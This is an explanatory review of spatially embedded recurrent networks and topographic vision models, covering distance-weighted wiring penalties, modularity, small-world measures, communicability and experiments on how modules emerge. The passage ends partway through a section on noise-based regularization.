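# Spatially embedded recurrent networks and topographic deep vision models

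## What does it mean for an artificial network to be laid out in space?

A spatially embedded neural network is an artificial neural network in which every unit has a position, so the distance between any two units is defined. In most artificial networks, the units are rows in a table of numbers, and the order of the rows carries no meaning. In brains, by contrast, neurons that sit near one another tend to do similar jobs. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) starts from this contrast. In recent years, researchers have assigned positions to the units of several kinds of network and added a training term that penalizes either long connections or differences in behaviour between neighbouring units. After training, some of these networks have features found in brains, such as densely linked modules or patches of units that respond mostly to faces.

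### Units, weights and training

A unit is an artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The further a weight is from zero, whether positive or negative, the stronger the connection, and a weight near zero amounts to no connection.

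Nobody sets the weights by hand. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and training lowers the loss by changing every weight a little at a time over many examples. Researchers often add a further term that depends on the weights alone and discourages some kinds of solution, a practice called regularization. L1 regularization charges for the absolute size of all the weights together:

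total loss = task loss + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Connections that contribute little to the task shrink towards zero, which leaves a sparse network. The penalty on a connection does not depend on how far apart its two units are.

The vision models in this field are mostly feedforward, meaning that signals pass through the layers once, from the image to the answer. Many are convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small filters at every place in the image. In a recurrent network, the units send their outputs back to one another, so what the network computes depends on its previous state. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) describes recurrent networks as powerful tools for modelling working memory and decision-making, but notes that standard ones leave out both the units' positions and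 the resources needed to connect them. Because any unit in a recurrent layer may connect to any other, the layer is also a wiring diagram, which researchers can compare with a diagram of the connections between brain regions.

### Why an ordinary layer has no layout

Take a fully connected layer somewhere in the middle of a network and swap two of its units, moving their incoming and outgoing weights along with them. The network computes exactly what it did before. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the reason in one line. What the layer passes on is a sum over its units,

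Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where x is the input, wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the constant of unit j, σ is the nonlinear function and aⱼ holds the outgoing weights. A sum comes out the same in any order. The argument carries over to a recurrent layer, provided one reorders the rows and the columns of its weight table together.

A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that the counts multiply from layer to layer. For a small network with three layers of 512 units, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total at 10^3498. Which ordering a training run ends in depends only on the random seed. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this reordering among several changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged. We therefore can't infer anything about what two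 units do from their having adjacent numbers in an ordinary layer.

Convolutional networks are a partial exception. *Interfaces and Modules* points out that their filters have a real geometry, because scrambling the positions in a filter makes it a different filter. Units that take input from neighbouring parts of the image are neighbours in a meaningful sense, an arrangement that neuroscientists call retinotopy. But a layer has many units with different filters at each place in the image, and the order of those filters is arbitrary. *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, by Margalit, Lee and colleagues, accordingly describes standard vision networks as having no spatial structure within a layer beyond retinotopy.

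When a penalty depends on distance, it matters where the units are placed. Suppose four units sit on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a single connection of strength 1 joins two of them. The wiring penalty (strength times length) is 1 if the connection joins the units at 0 and 1, and 3 if it joins the units at 0 and 3. Shuffling the units among the positions can therefore triple the wiring penalty without changing the network's output or its L1 penalty. Once the wiring penalty is part of the loss, some arrangements have a lower loss than others, and training can move towards them. An L1 penalty can make a network sparser but cannot favour one layout over another, so an L1 network is the natural control in experiments on distance.

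Giving a network's units coordinates would not change the loss unless it included a penalty that depended on them. Conversely, the units in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) have no positions, and the paper argues that imposing brain-like wiring on such a model adds a constraint without the pressure that would make it beneficial.

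### What there is to explain in the brain

The oldest observation is that nerve fibres take up space and energy, and that most connections in a brain are short. In *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, Budd and Kisvárday (2012) distinguish construction cost, the total length of all connections, from routing cost, the length of the path a signal takes between two points. Reducing one can increase the other. A network built with the least possible wire sends signals on long detours, while a hub connected directly to every other point provides short routes but uses a lot of wire.

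Real nervous systems lie in between. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) recounts an earlier calculation that rearranged the parts to save wire while keeping every connection. This could reduce the total wire length to 64% of its actual value in the macaque cortex and to 52% in the worm *C. elegans*. Part of the excess comes from long connections, which *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) describes as few but important.

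Chen and colleagues then did the reverse, holding the positions fixed and letting a computer search choose the connections. When the search minimized only wire length, nearly all the connections were local and no hubs formed. When it also favored short routes, it produced hubs close to the real ones over part of the range of weightings, and modules like the real ones over a broad range. The modules depended heavily on the positions, since neurons and brain areas already lie in clumps. Much of the real wiring remained unexplained.

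A module is a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Merely counting the links between groups is a poor test, because a "division" that puts every node in one group has no links between groups at all. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, therefore subtracts what chance would produce. The resulting measure is modularity, or Q, which *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) writes group by group:

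Q = Σ [ l/M − (d/2M)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. M is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number of links inside the group, and d is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes, where a node's degree is its number of links. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group, and the second is the share expected if every node kept its degree but the links fell at random.

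Two triangles joined by a single link, for example, have seven links, three inside each triangle and one between them. In each triangle, two nodes have degree 2 and the third, where the bridge attaches, has degree 3, so d is 7. Treating each triangle as a group, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 3/7 − 1/4, or about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. Q drops to about 0.12 under a worse split that moves one bridge node into the other triangle's group, and to exactly 0 when all six nodes are in one group. For a trained network, researchers can replace the counts of links with sums of absolute weights.

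The maximum of Q is 1. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* reports that networks with strong community structure usually have a Q between 0.3 and 0.7. It also reports that the search algorithms return some division even for a completely random network, so a value of Q has to be interpreted by comparison.

Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014), in *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, ran a demanding test of how far wiring length explains the organisation of the human cortex. They took a map of 998 regions and 17,865 connections and randomly rewired it in three ways: with no limit on length, with each region's wiring length kept at its real value, and with shorter wiring than the real cortex has. The length-limited versions kept much of the cortex's hierarchy, but the real map was more modular than all three. Short wiring therefore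 only partly explains the brain's modules, and something else must account for the rest.

Brains are also small-world networks: they combine dense local clusters with short paths between any two points. A ring in which each node links only to its nearest neighbours has the clusters, but a signal needs many steps to get across. Redirect a few of the links to random nodes and the typical path shortens sharply, while most of the clusters survive. To put a number on this, Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, compare a network with a random one that has as many nodes and links:

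S = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

C is the clustering, the proportion of cases in which two neighbours of a node also link to each other, and L is the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. In the two-triangle network, C is 0.6 and L is 1.8. A network counts as small-world when S exceeds 1. Humphries and Gurney found an S of 3.21 for the nervous system of *C. elegans* and 1.53 for the macaque cortex. *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain* reviews an MRI study of 124 people that found 2.04 for the human cortex, though the study inferred connections from regions whose thickness varied together.

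S depends on a network's size and density, so the worm is not necessarily twice as small-world as the monkey. Across 27 real networks, from power grids to film casts, S grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, and the worm's map has 277 nodes against the macaque's 95. S also falls towards 1 as a network becomes dense, because every node is then close to every other. *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks* (Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett, 2016) criticizes the usual small-world measures for this dependence on density and for ignoring the strength of connections. Both criticisms apply to trained artificial networks, where nearly every connection has some weight and the experimenter has to decide which ones count as links.

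Topography is an arrangement in which neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. One example is the orientation map in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. Many neurons there respond best to edges of one particular tilt. The preferred tilt changes smoothly across the surface, and at certain points all the tilts meet like the vanes of a pinwheel. *Neuroscientists use AI to simulate how the brain makes sense* (Ramachandran, 2024) gives the example of a clock, where neighbouring groups of these neurons fire one after another as the second hand sweeps round.

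Higher in the visual hierarchy, in the ventral temporal cortex on the underside of the brain, neurons respond more strongly to some categories of object than to others, and those with the same preference cluster in category-selective patches. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) name faces, bodies and scenes as the most prominent categories and treat it as unsettled how far such selectivity extends to other objects. Margalit and colleagues stress that the patches have typical sizes, numbers and spacings. Matching these is a harder test for a model than producing a face patch somewhere.

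### Charging for length, or rewarding similar neighbours

Builders of spatial networks have gone about this in two ways. The first is to charge for wire directly, by putting distance into the L1 formula:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between units i and j. A strong long connection now costs more than a strong short one and survives only if it improves performance on the task enough to pay for itself. This family consists mainly of recurrent networks, among them the spatially embedded recurrent neural network (seRNN) that Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its results are mostly statements about wiring diagrams, in terms such as Q and S. Some members take their layout from anatomy: the networks in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* learn a cognitive task with their units arranged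 like the regions of a real brain.

In the second family, the modeller places the units of a layer on a two-dimensional grid, the cortical sheet, and adds a spatial loss that penalizes differences between neighbouring units rather than the connections themselves. The topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN) of Margalit and colleagues compares the units' responses to images, while other versions compare their weights. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026), for example, adds α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖², summed over adjacent pairs on the grid, where wᵢ is the list of all incoming weights of unit i and α sets the strength of the penalty. These are mostly vision models, and they produce a map. An older technique, the self-organizing map, can rearrange the units of a trained network into a similar map, but Deb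 and colleagues point out that this leaves the underlying representations unchanged.

The families share the assumption that neurons that respond alike also exchange many signals, so placing them side by side saves wire. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) therefore calls similarity between neighbours a proxy for minimizing wiring cost that is easy to train on. Margalit and colleagues found some support for this proxy in that the TDANN reduced the wiring needed between its layers, although nothing in its loss measures wire.

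The literature sometimes blurs the distinction between penalizing wiring length directly and penalizing a proxy for it. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, for example, cites the TDANN as a model that penalizes wiring length, though the TDANN does so only indirectly. The distinction matters because a network can have modular wiring or a smooth map without having both, so a finding from one family of models is at most suggestive about the other.

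For anyone who wants to use such networks for more than modeling the brain, one thing that needs testing is whether spatial order makes a network easier to interpret. On a map, similar units are close together, so a researcher who finds a unit that responds to faces has a reason to examine its neighbors, unlike in an ordinary layer. It might also be possible to study or switch off a whole region at once. But single units in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, and moving similar units together would not necessarily change that. Ranka and colleagues say the key open question is whether this kind of reorganization improves the standard measures of interpretability.

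Adding a spatial term to the loss can reduce task performance, because any extra term can pull the weights away from the values that suit the task best. The TDANN classified 43.9% of images correctly with the spatial loss, and the same network classified 48.5% correctly without it. Ranka and colleagues, who used a different architecture and fewer image categories, found that accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points at their strongest setting and by no measurable amount at a weaker one.

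## How does a spatially embedded recurrent network trade task success against wiring?

The seRNN is an ordinary recurrent network trained with a penalty based on the distance-weighted form of L1. In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) placed the units of the recurrent layer at fixed positions in a three-dimensional box. Distance matters only during training, where it affects which connections survive. When the trained network runs, a signal crosses every connection in one time step, regardless of length, and deleting the coordinates would not change the network's answers. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper was therefore slightly misleading when it said that distant units have more difficulty communicating.

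### Pricing a connection by its length

When the penalty includes distance, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty sum if its connection has length 1 and 2.0 if it has length 4, before the sum is multiplied by λ. An L1 penalty would add 0.5 in both cases.

Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, used the same layout as the original work, with 100 units evenly spaced on a 5 by 5 by 4 grid. A distance of 4 is therefore the length of a row of five units, and the longest possible connection, between opposite corners, is about 6.4. Short connections are scarce, since only 235 of the 4,950 pairs of units are immediate neighbours.

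The task loss in these networks is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over trials. If λ is 0.05, a weight of 0.5 at distance 4 adds 0.1 to the total loss. The connection is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by at least that much, which roughly corresponds to raising the probability of the right answer from 0.81 to 0.90. For the same weight at distance 1, a rise from roughly 0.88 to 0.90 is enough.

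Training changes the weights in small steps rather than evaluating whole connections in this way. At each step, the penalty pulls a weight towards zero with a force of λ times the distance, while the task loss pulls it in the direction that improves the answers. The weight settles where the two pulls cancel. Strengthening a connection of length 4 slightly must therefore reduce the task loss four times as much as the same change to a connection of length 1. If the reduction is smaller than that even when the connection is very weak, the weight shrinks towards zero.

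A network can lower its wiring cost by weakening its weights or by putting its strong weights on short connections. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* isolates the second effect by measuring where the network's wiring cost falls between the lowest and highest values that any pairing of its own weights and connection lengths could give. For weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and lengths of 1 and 4, the best pairing gives a wiring cost of 0.9 and the worst gives 2.1.

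### Adding the indirect routes

The full seRNN loss has one more factor:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is the communicability of units i and j, a measure of how easily signals pass between them over all direct and indirect routes. Estrada and Hatano (2007), in *Communicability in complex networks*, introduced it because measures based on shortest paths ignore every other route. Gossip, in their example, may go back and forth several times before it reaches someone. They therefore counted every walk between two nodes, including walks that revisit the same node, and gave longer walks less weight. If A is the table of links, the entries of A² count the walks of two steps, those of A³ the walks of three steps, and so on:

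C = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … = exp(A)

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A two-step walk counts for a half, a three-step walk for a sixth and a ten-step walk for less than a millionth.

In a trained network the links have strengths, and a single unit with very large weights could dominate the whole table. The seRNN therefore uses a normalized version, which divides each weight by the square root of the product of its two units' strengths:

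C = exp(S^(−1/2) |W| S^(−1/2))

W is the matrix of recurrent weights. S is a diagonal matrix of the units' strengths, where a unit's strength is the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

For example, in a row of three units joined by two links of strength 1, the middle unit has strength 2 and the end units have strength 1, so each link becomes 1/√2, or about 0.71. The direct step between neighbours contributes 0.71, three-step walks add 0.71/6, or 0.12, and longer walks add very little, for a total of about 0.83. The two ends share no link, but signals can pass between them through the middle unit. The two-step walk contributes 0.71 × 0.71 / 2, or 0.25, and longer walks bring the total to 0.27. The penalty for the two ends is still zero because this total is multiplied by the weight between them, which is zero.

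The usual explanation of this factor, that it raises the penalty on redundant connections, holds only if the units' strengths stay the same. In that case, if signals can already pass between two units by other routes, C is high and a direct connection between them is penalised more. But adding a third link of strength 1 between the two ends of the row turns it into a triangle and changes the end units' strengths. Every pair now has both a direct and an indirect route, yet C for the original neighbours falls from 0.83 to 0.70, because each end unit now divides its strength between two links.

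Six units can be connected by six links, all of strength 1 and length 1, as either one ring or two separate triangles. Every unit has strength 2 in both arrangements, and an L1 penalty or a distance penalty is the same for both. But the communicability C between linked units is about 0.57 in the ring and 0.70 in the triangles, where a two-step path also connects each linked pair. The seRNN penalty is therefore about a quarter higher for the triangles. Dense clusters consist of triangles, so on this arithmetic alone, one wouldn't expect the communicability factor to build modules. Finding out what it does during training would take experiments that separate the terms.

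*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes the factor as encouraging structure that is economical in space and efficient in communication, whereas *Paying the price for reach* describes it as discouraging connections that are long, strong and part of highly communicable pathways. The second description is closer to the formula, which contains only a penalty and no reward for good communication. Any communication efficiency in the network must come from the task loss, which rises when signals fail to arrive.

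The factor also makes λ hard to compare between kinds of network. In a layer of 100 units that are all connected equally strongly, C is only about 0.017 for each pair. With an average distance of about 3, the penalty on a typical weight is roughly a twentieth of the L1 penalty at the same λ. As connections disappear, C grows for the remaining ones. Comparing one seRNN with one L1 network at the same λ would therefore be nearly meaningless, so researchers train many networks over a range of penalty strengths.

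Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, point out that every measure for counting routes, including communicability, assumes something about how signals spread. Communicability fits a cascade in continuous time. The resolvent, a related measure that multiplies a walk's contribution by the same constant for every further step, fits a cascade that leaks. They also argue that a network with few weights can still have many pathways, because a handful of strong connections can carry signals between many pairs of units.

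To test whether routes matter, Sharma and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on tasks such as averaging groups of noisy inputs over five time steps. They then summed the signed contributions of all walks from each input to each output. In the averaging task, these sums had a correlation of 0.99 with the ideal input-output map, compared with 0.24 for the recurrent weights alone. Part of this gap arises because the order of the recurrent units is arbitrary, so their weight matrix could hardly match the ideal map even if it were perfectly modular. Stronger evidence is that penalizing the sums gave a lower test error than L1 at the best setting of each, and the error rose much less as the penalty grew. These networks had no spatial positions and used the resolvent, so the result supports penalizing routes in general rather than the seRNN's particular formula.

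### A task with very little in it

Achterberg and colleagues trained 1,000 seRNNs and 1,000 L1 networks on a task that the University of Cambridge called a simplified version of maze navigation. The task is much simpler than a maze because the network makes only one move. Sheeran and colleagues, who reused the task, describe a 3 by 3 grid with a goal in one of the four corners. The network receives the goal's location for 20 time steps, then no input for 10. For the last 20 time steps, it receives two possible moves and must pick the one that leads closer to the goal.

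The network has to remember the goal through the delay and combine it with the options. Rovný, Akarca and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained spatially embedded recurrent neural networks*, describe a version with eight inputs and four outputs. Four goals and six pairs of options make at most 24 different trials, ignoring input noise. Random guessing among the four outputs would give 25% accuracy, and a network that ignored the goal but picked one of the two options would get 50%. Sheeran and colleagues report on networks that exceeded 90%.

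The wiring penalty applies only to the recurrent weights. Every recurrent unit receives all the inputs and contributes to all the outputs, and those connections are not penalized. A unit's connection to itself also adds no penalty, because its length is zero, and it can hold the goal through the delay. In principle, then, units with no connections to one another could solve the task with the lowest possible wiring penalty. Some would store the goal, others would store it until a particular option appeared, and the output weights would combine the two.

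The trained seRNNs did not end up there. Their modules therefore result from gradual training under a penalty, and neither the task nor saving wire strictly requires them. This weakens the argument that modules are the best available compromise between task success and wiring, but the modules are still interesting because a brain is not a perfect optimizer either.

Rovný and colleagues, who applied the method to the layout of a real brain, describe relying on this one task as a shortcoming. Sheeran and colleagues partly addressed it by training spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, to recognize spoken digits in English and German. The networks were more than 45% accurate, compared with 5% for chance among the 20 possible answers. Those with the seRNN penalty again became more modular than those with L1. The greater modularity therefore does not depend on the grid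 task, although the digits task leaves the same freedom in the input and output connections.

### The wiring that training leaves behind

Both kinds of network become more modular as they learn the grid task, and the seRNNs end up more modular than the L1 networks. In the 2022 preprint of the seRNN paper, the difference in modularity (Q) had a Cohen's d of 1.07, and the difference in small-worldness had a d of 0.59. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the values in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen seRNN is more modular than a randomly chosen L1 network about 78% of the time, and more small-world about 66% of the time. Penalty strength (λ) varied within each group, which adds to the spread, so a different range of λ would have given a different d.

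Sheeran and colleagues also measured the Shannon entropy of the weights, because Q alone does not measure how orderly the wiring is. Entropy is high when strength is spread evenly over the connections and low when a few connections hold most of it. The more modular seRNNs had lower entropy, whereas the modular L1 networks had high entropy. L1 networks can apparently become modular in many ways, while the spatial penalty allows fewer.

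In an example seRNN, longer connections tended to be weaker. The correlation between connection strength and length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. The L1 network showed no such relation. At the end of training, length still left most of the variation in the seRNN's connection strengths unexplained, as one would expect if the task preserves some long connections. The University of Cambridge also reports that the seRNNs developed hubs.

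Achterberg and colleagues then asked what kind of growth rule could have produced such wiring. In neuroscience, a generative model grows an artificial network link by link and compares the result with a real one. The probability of each new link depends on two things:

probability of a link ∝ dᵃ × mᵇ

where d is the distance between the two nodes, m is some further property of the pair, and the researcher tunes the exponents a and b for the best fit. In a homophily rule, m measures how similar the two nodes' existing connections are, so nodes with neighbours in common tend to link to each other. *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro* applied such models to recordings from neurons growing in a dish. Homophily combined with distance fitted the networks better than distance alone, and better than distance combined with how well connected the neurons were.

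Homophily rules, which favour links between units with shared neighbours, also fitted the trained seRNNs, although the loss has no term that rewards such links. Among links of equal strength, the communicability factor even penalises them more heavily. The likeness to living neurons is therefore a real finding about the finished wiring, but weaker evidence about how it formed. Where most links are short, units that lie close together will often share neighbours anyway, and a rule can reproduce the finished wiring without resembling the steps of training.

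### Where the goal is kept, and by which units

The spatial penalty also changed what the units responded to and where those units were located. In the seRNNs, units that carried information about the goal clustered together in the box, while information about the choice spread more widely. The inputs cannot explain this, because they reach every unit equally. A likely reason is that the goal disappears before the options arrive, so the recurrent connections have to maintain it, and connections between close neighbours can do so with the smallest wiring penalty. The options, by contrast, stay visible until the decision, so every unit keeps receiving them directly.

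Achterberg and colleagues found that units in the seRNNs specialized less in either the goal or the choice than units in the L1 networks did, even though seRNNs are modular. For each unit, they measured how much of its activity the goal explained and how much the choice explained, then correlated the two measures across the units of each network. A strongly negative correlation means that units carrying much information about one carry little about the other. The preprint gives a median correlation of −0.303 for the L1 networks and −0.057 for the seRNNs.

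This is mixed selectivity, a code in which single units respond to combinations of task variables, as neurons in primate cortex often do. A correlation near zero means that how much information a seRNN unit carries about the goal barely predicts how much it carries about the choice. It does not mean that every unit responds equally to both. The spatial penalty made it harder to label each unit, even though it gathered the goal units in one place.

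The seRNNs also solved the task with lower average activity, which Achterberg and colleagues interpret as saving energy. The loss function does not penalize activity. Some of the reduction may come from weaker recurrent connections, because smaller weights pass on smaller signals.

Sheeran and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the weight table to study how activity develops over time. Each eigenvalue describes how one pattern of activity would grow, fade or oscillate if the units were linear. As the penalty became stronger, the seRNNs' eigenvalues lost their imaginary parts, which describe rotation between patterns. The researchers attribute this to the penalty treating both directions of a connection alike, since a connection from i to j is exactly as long as one from j to i. This makes the weight table more symmetrical, and a symmetrical table has only real eigenvalues. The eigenvalues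 also varied more than in L1 networks, which might allow some patterns to fade quickly and others slowly. They suggest that wiring limits could give brains a variety of timescales in the same way, but this remains a hypothesis.

### How strong the penalty has to be

Achterberg and colleagues found the brain-like features together only in a limited, intermediate range of λ, where the networks still solved the task. When the penalty is weak, the network keeps nearly every useful connection, whatever its length, and differs little from an ordinary one. A very strong penalty removes connections that the network relies on to remember and choose, so accuracy falls.

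One setting of λ produces modules, small-world wiring and mixed selectivity together, though these could have appeared at quite different strengths. A sceptic could object that the experimenters searched for the most brain-like setting, but they did not tune λ separately for each feature. How impressive the coincidence is depends on how independent the features are. Modularity and small-worldness should appear together, because clusters of short connections raise both. It is more surprising that mixed selectivity appears in the same range, since there is no obvious reason why short connections would produce units with mixed responses.

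*Paying the price for reach* addresses whether the range depends on network size. Aslan and Nitschke trained networks of 50, 100 and 200 units with the full seRNN penalty, 20 for each combination of size and penalty strength. The network sees one of four seasons, waits, then sees one of six food colours and decides whether to eat. Yellow food is safe in every season, black in none, and the other colours in one each: red in autumn, blue in winter, green in spring and purple in summer.

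As the penalty λ rose from 0.01 to 0.25, the typical connection became shorter in networks of every size, though a few long connections remained even at the strongest penalty. The total weight fell steeply, then levelled off or rose a little, perhaps because the local connections that were left had to do more of the work. At strong penalties, most of the pruning happened early in training, and the networks learned more slowly. All the networks were small-world by the usual test, and generally more so at higher λ.

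Modularity changed less uniformly. In the networks of 100 and 200 units, Q rose with the penalty to between 0.15 and 0.18, well below the values typical of networks with strong communities. In the 50-unit networks, Q started at about 0.26 with a weak penalty, then fell before rising again. Some of that high starting value may come from the search algorithm rather than the wiring. There were no L1 networks for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to distance.

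Aslan and Nitschke place the useful range at a penalty strength (λ) of 0.05 to 0.10, where the structure is brain-like and accuracy stays high. They conclude that larger networks need a weaker penalty, but the evidence for this is thin. Accuracy peaked at a λ of 0.03 for 50 units, 0.05 for 100 and 0.01 for 200, so the best λ did not fall steadily with size. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between sizes at any λ. Modularity and small-worldness did differ significantly at some values, but this shows only that size affects structure.

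The accuracy figures also make the networks look better than they are. If all seasons and colours are equally common, a network that forgets the season and eats only yellow food is right in 20 of the 24 combinations, or 83% of the time. Remembering the season can therefore add at most about 17 percentage points. The 200-unit networks fell to an average of 88.3% at a λ of 0.16, so they kept less than a third of that gain. The 95% that Aslan and Nitschke report for the useful range corresponds to about 70% of it.

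The same λ also exerts different pressure at different network sizes. In an evenly connected layer, C is about 0.034 with 50 units and 0.009 with 200, because each unit's strength is divided among more connections. Distances grow by only about 60%, so at the start of training the penalty on a typical connection in the larger network is less than half that in the smaller one. Finding out how the useful range depends on size would require correcting λ for this difference first.

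## Does distance create the modules, or would sparsity alone do it?

The seRNN experiments also included L1 networks, whose penalty did not depend on distance. These networks became modular too, but less so than the seRNNs. Perhaps any pressure to use few connections produces modules, and distance only strengthens the effect.

The claim that distance creates modules predates the seRNN by three decades. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) started from evidence that the newborn brain may be less modular than the adult one, and asked what could make modules form during learning. They placed units in space and trained them with a bias toward short connections. The trained systems tended to divide tasks into subtasks, and their recurrent parts came to run independently of one another. Units received signals from and sent signals to small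 local areas, and the systems had some features of topographic maps. One bias seemed to yield both modules and maps, which later researchers have mostly studied in separate models. It remained unclear whether the connections had to be short or whether having few of them would be enough.

### Counting connections is enough

*Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, by Bullinaria, used simulated evolution to design networks that identified which of nine small patterns an image contained and which of nine locations the pattern occupied. The networks that learned fastest had the most offspring. Each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the outputs) could serve the "what" task, the "where" task or both. With no limit on connections and a cross-entropy loss, every hidden unit evolved to serve both tasks. Sharing gave each task more units, and this benefit outweighed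 any interference between the tasks.

Bullinaria then capped the proportion of possible connections that a network could have. The units had no positions, so no connection was longer than another. In networks with 72 hidden units, the number of shared units fell almost linearly as the cap tightened, and reached about zero when half of the possible connections were allowed.

The straight line follows from counting connections. If both tasks have nine outputs, a network in which each hidden unit serves only one task uses exactly half of the possible connections from hidden units to outputs. If half of the units are shared, it uses three quarters. The evolved networks stayed close to this line, so they must have met the cap mainly by having fewer shared units rather than by removing connections everywhere. When the cap was tight, networks with separate modules learned faster.

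Whether modules evolved also depended on the task and the learning rule. They evolved without a cap for one pair of simple classification tasks, and also for the what-and-where task when the loss was squared error, which gives very little correction when an output is badly wrong. If learning one task disrupts the other, the damage is then hard to undo, so keeping the tasks separate helps.

Bullinaria's longer account, *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, explains that connection lengths were left out because they are difficult to model without building in a bias toward modules. It also describes an earlier model by Bowers and Bullinaria, in which connections grew along simulated chemical gradients. Modules appeared in that model only after the modellers limited connection length and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart. Distance mattered there, but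 the modellers had already assigned the tasks to different places.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, compared connection length and number directly. They knew that a later attempt with other learning algorithms had failed to reproduce Jacobs and Jordan's result. Their networks had an eight-pixel artificial retina and had to report whether its left and right halves both contained a target pattern. In one set of 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured a low wiring cost, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections.

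After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. This difference alone would be weak evidence, because Q tends to rise when a network has fewer links. In an extreme case, 50 links that pair off 100 units give a Q of 0.98, whichever units they join. But in 56% of the runs with a wiring cost, the most modular split of the network also matched the task, putting the left and right inputs in different modules. This never happened in the runs without the cost. The median network with a wiring cost also solved the task perfectly, while the median network without one was right 98% of the time.

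Clune and colleagues then penalized the number of connections instead of their length. Modularity and accuracy were again significantly higher than in the runs without a penalty. In another variant, they kept the length penalty but shuffled the positions of the inputs, which mixed left and right pixels. The median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the original 0.42.

Even in the main experiment, distance played a weaker role than in a seRNN, where units have fixed positions that shape the wiring. The program fixed only the inputs and outputs in place. Before measuring connection length, it moved each network's internal units to the positions that needed the least wire, so the layout followed from the wiring.

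When Clune and colleagues made mutations ten times as likely to delete a connection as to add one, the networks became neither sparser nor more modular. Selection for accuracy presumably preserved the connections the networks were using. A wiring penalty works differently because it favours networks that do the same job with less wiring.

The networks with a wiring cost also adapted faster to a related task, which was to detect whether either half contained a target, instead of whether both did. They took a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. Clune and colleagues credit the modules, but *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* casts some doubt on this. Its experimenters prevented modules from forming, so the networks evolved under a wiring cost were no more modular than those selected for performance alone, but they still adapted faster. Networks with low-cost wiring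 therefore don't have to be modular, and modules are not the only reason they adapt easily.

### Modules from noise

Networks can form modules without an explicit penalty on connections. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained feedforward networks with four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different random function of just one input, so the ideal modular network has four separate channels. Many other solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and separate them later, and ordinary training tends to find these.

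Qian and colleagues added random noise to the output of every hidden unit during training, with a variance that depended on the unit's activity:

noise variance ∝ |h|^α

where h is the unit's output. With α at 0, the noise is equally strong for every unit, and no modules formed. With α at 1 or 2, more active units are noisier, and the networks developed four channels. Real neurons also tend to fire more variably when they fire faster.

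A network without modules can get the right answer even if its first output receives signals that depend on the other three inputs, as long as those signals cancel out exactly. Noise disturbs this cancellation. When noise grows with activity, every unit that carries irrelevant signals adds error, so separate channels are more accurate. In a network with one hidden layer, constant noise has the same average effect as L2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of squared weights. That sum can stay the same when the network mixes its inputs, so separating them brings no advantage.

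The researchers could also replace the noise with a fixed penalty:

penalty = Σ wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α

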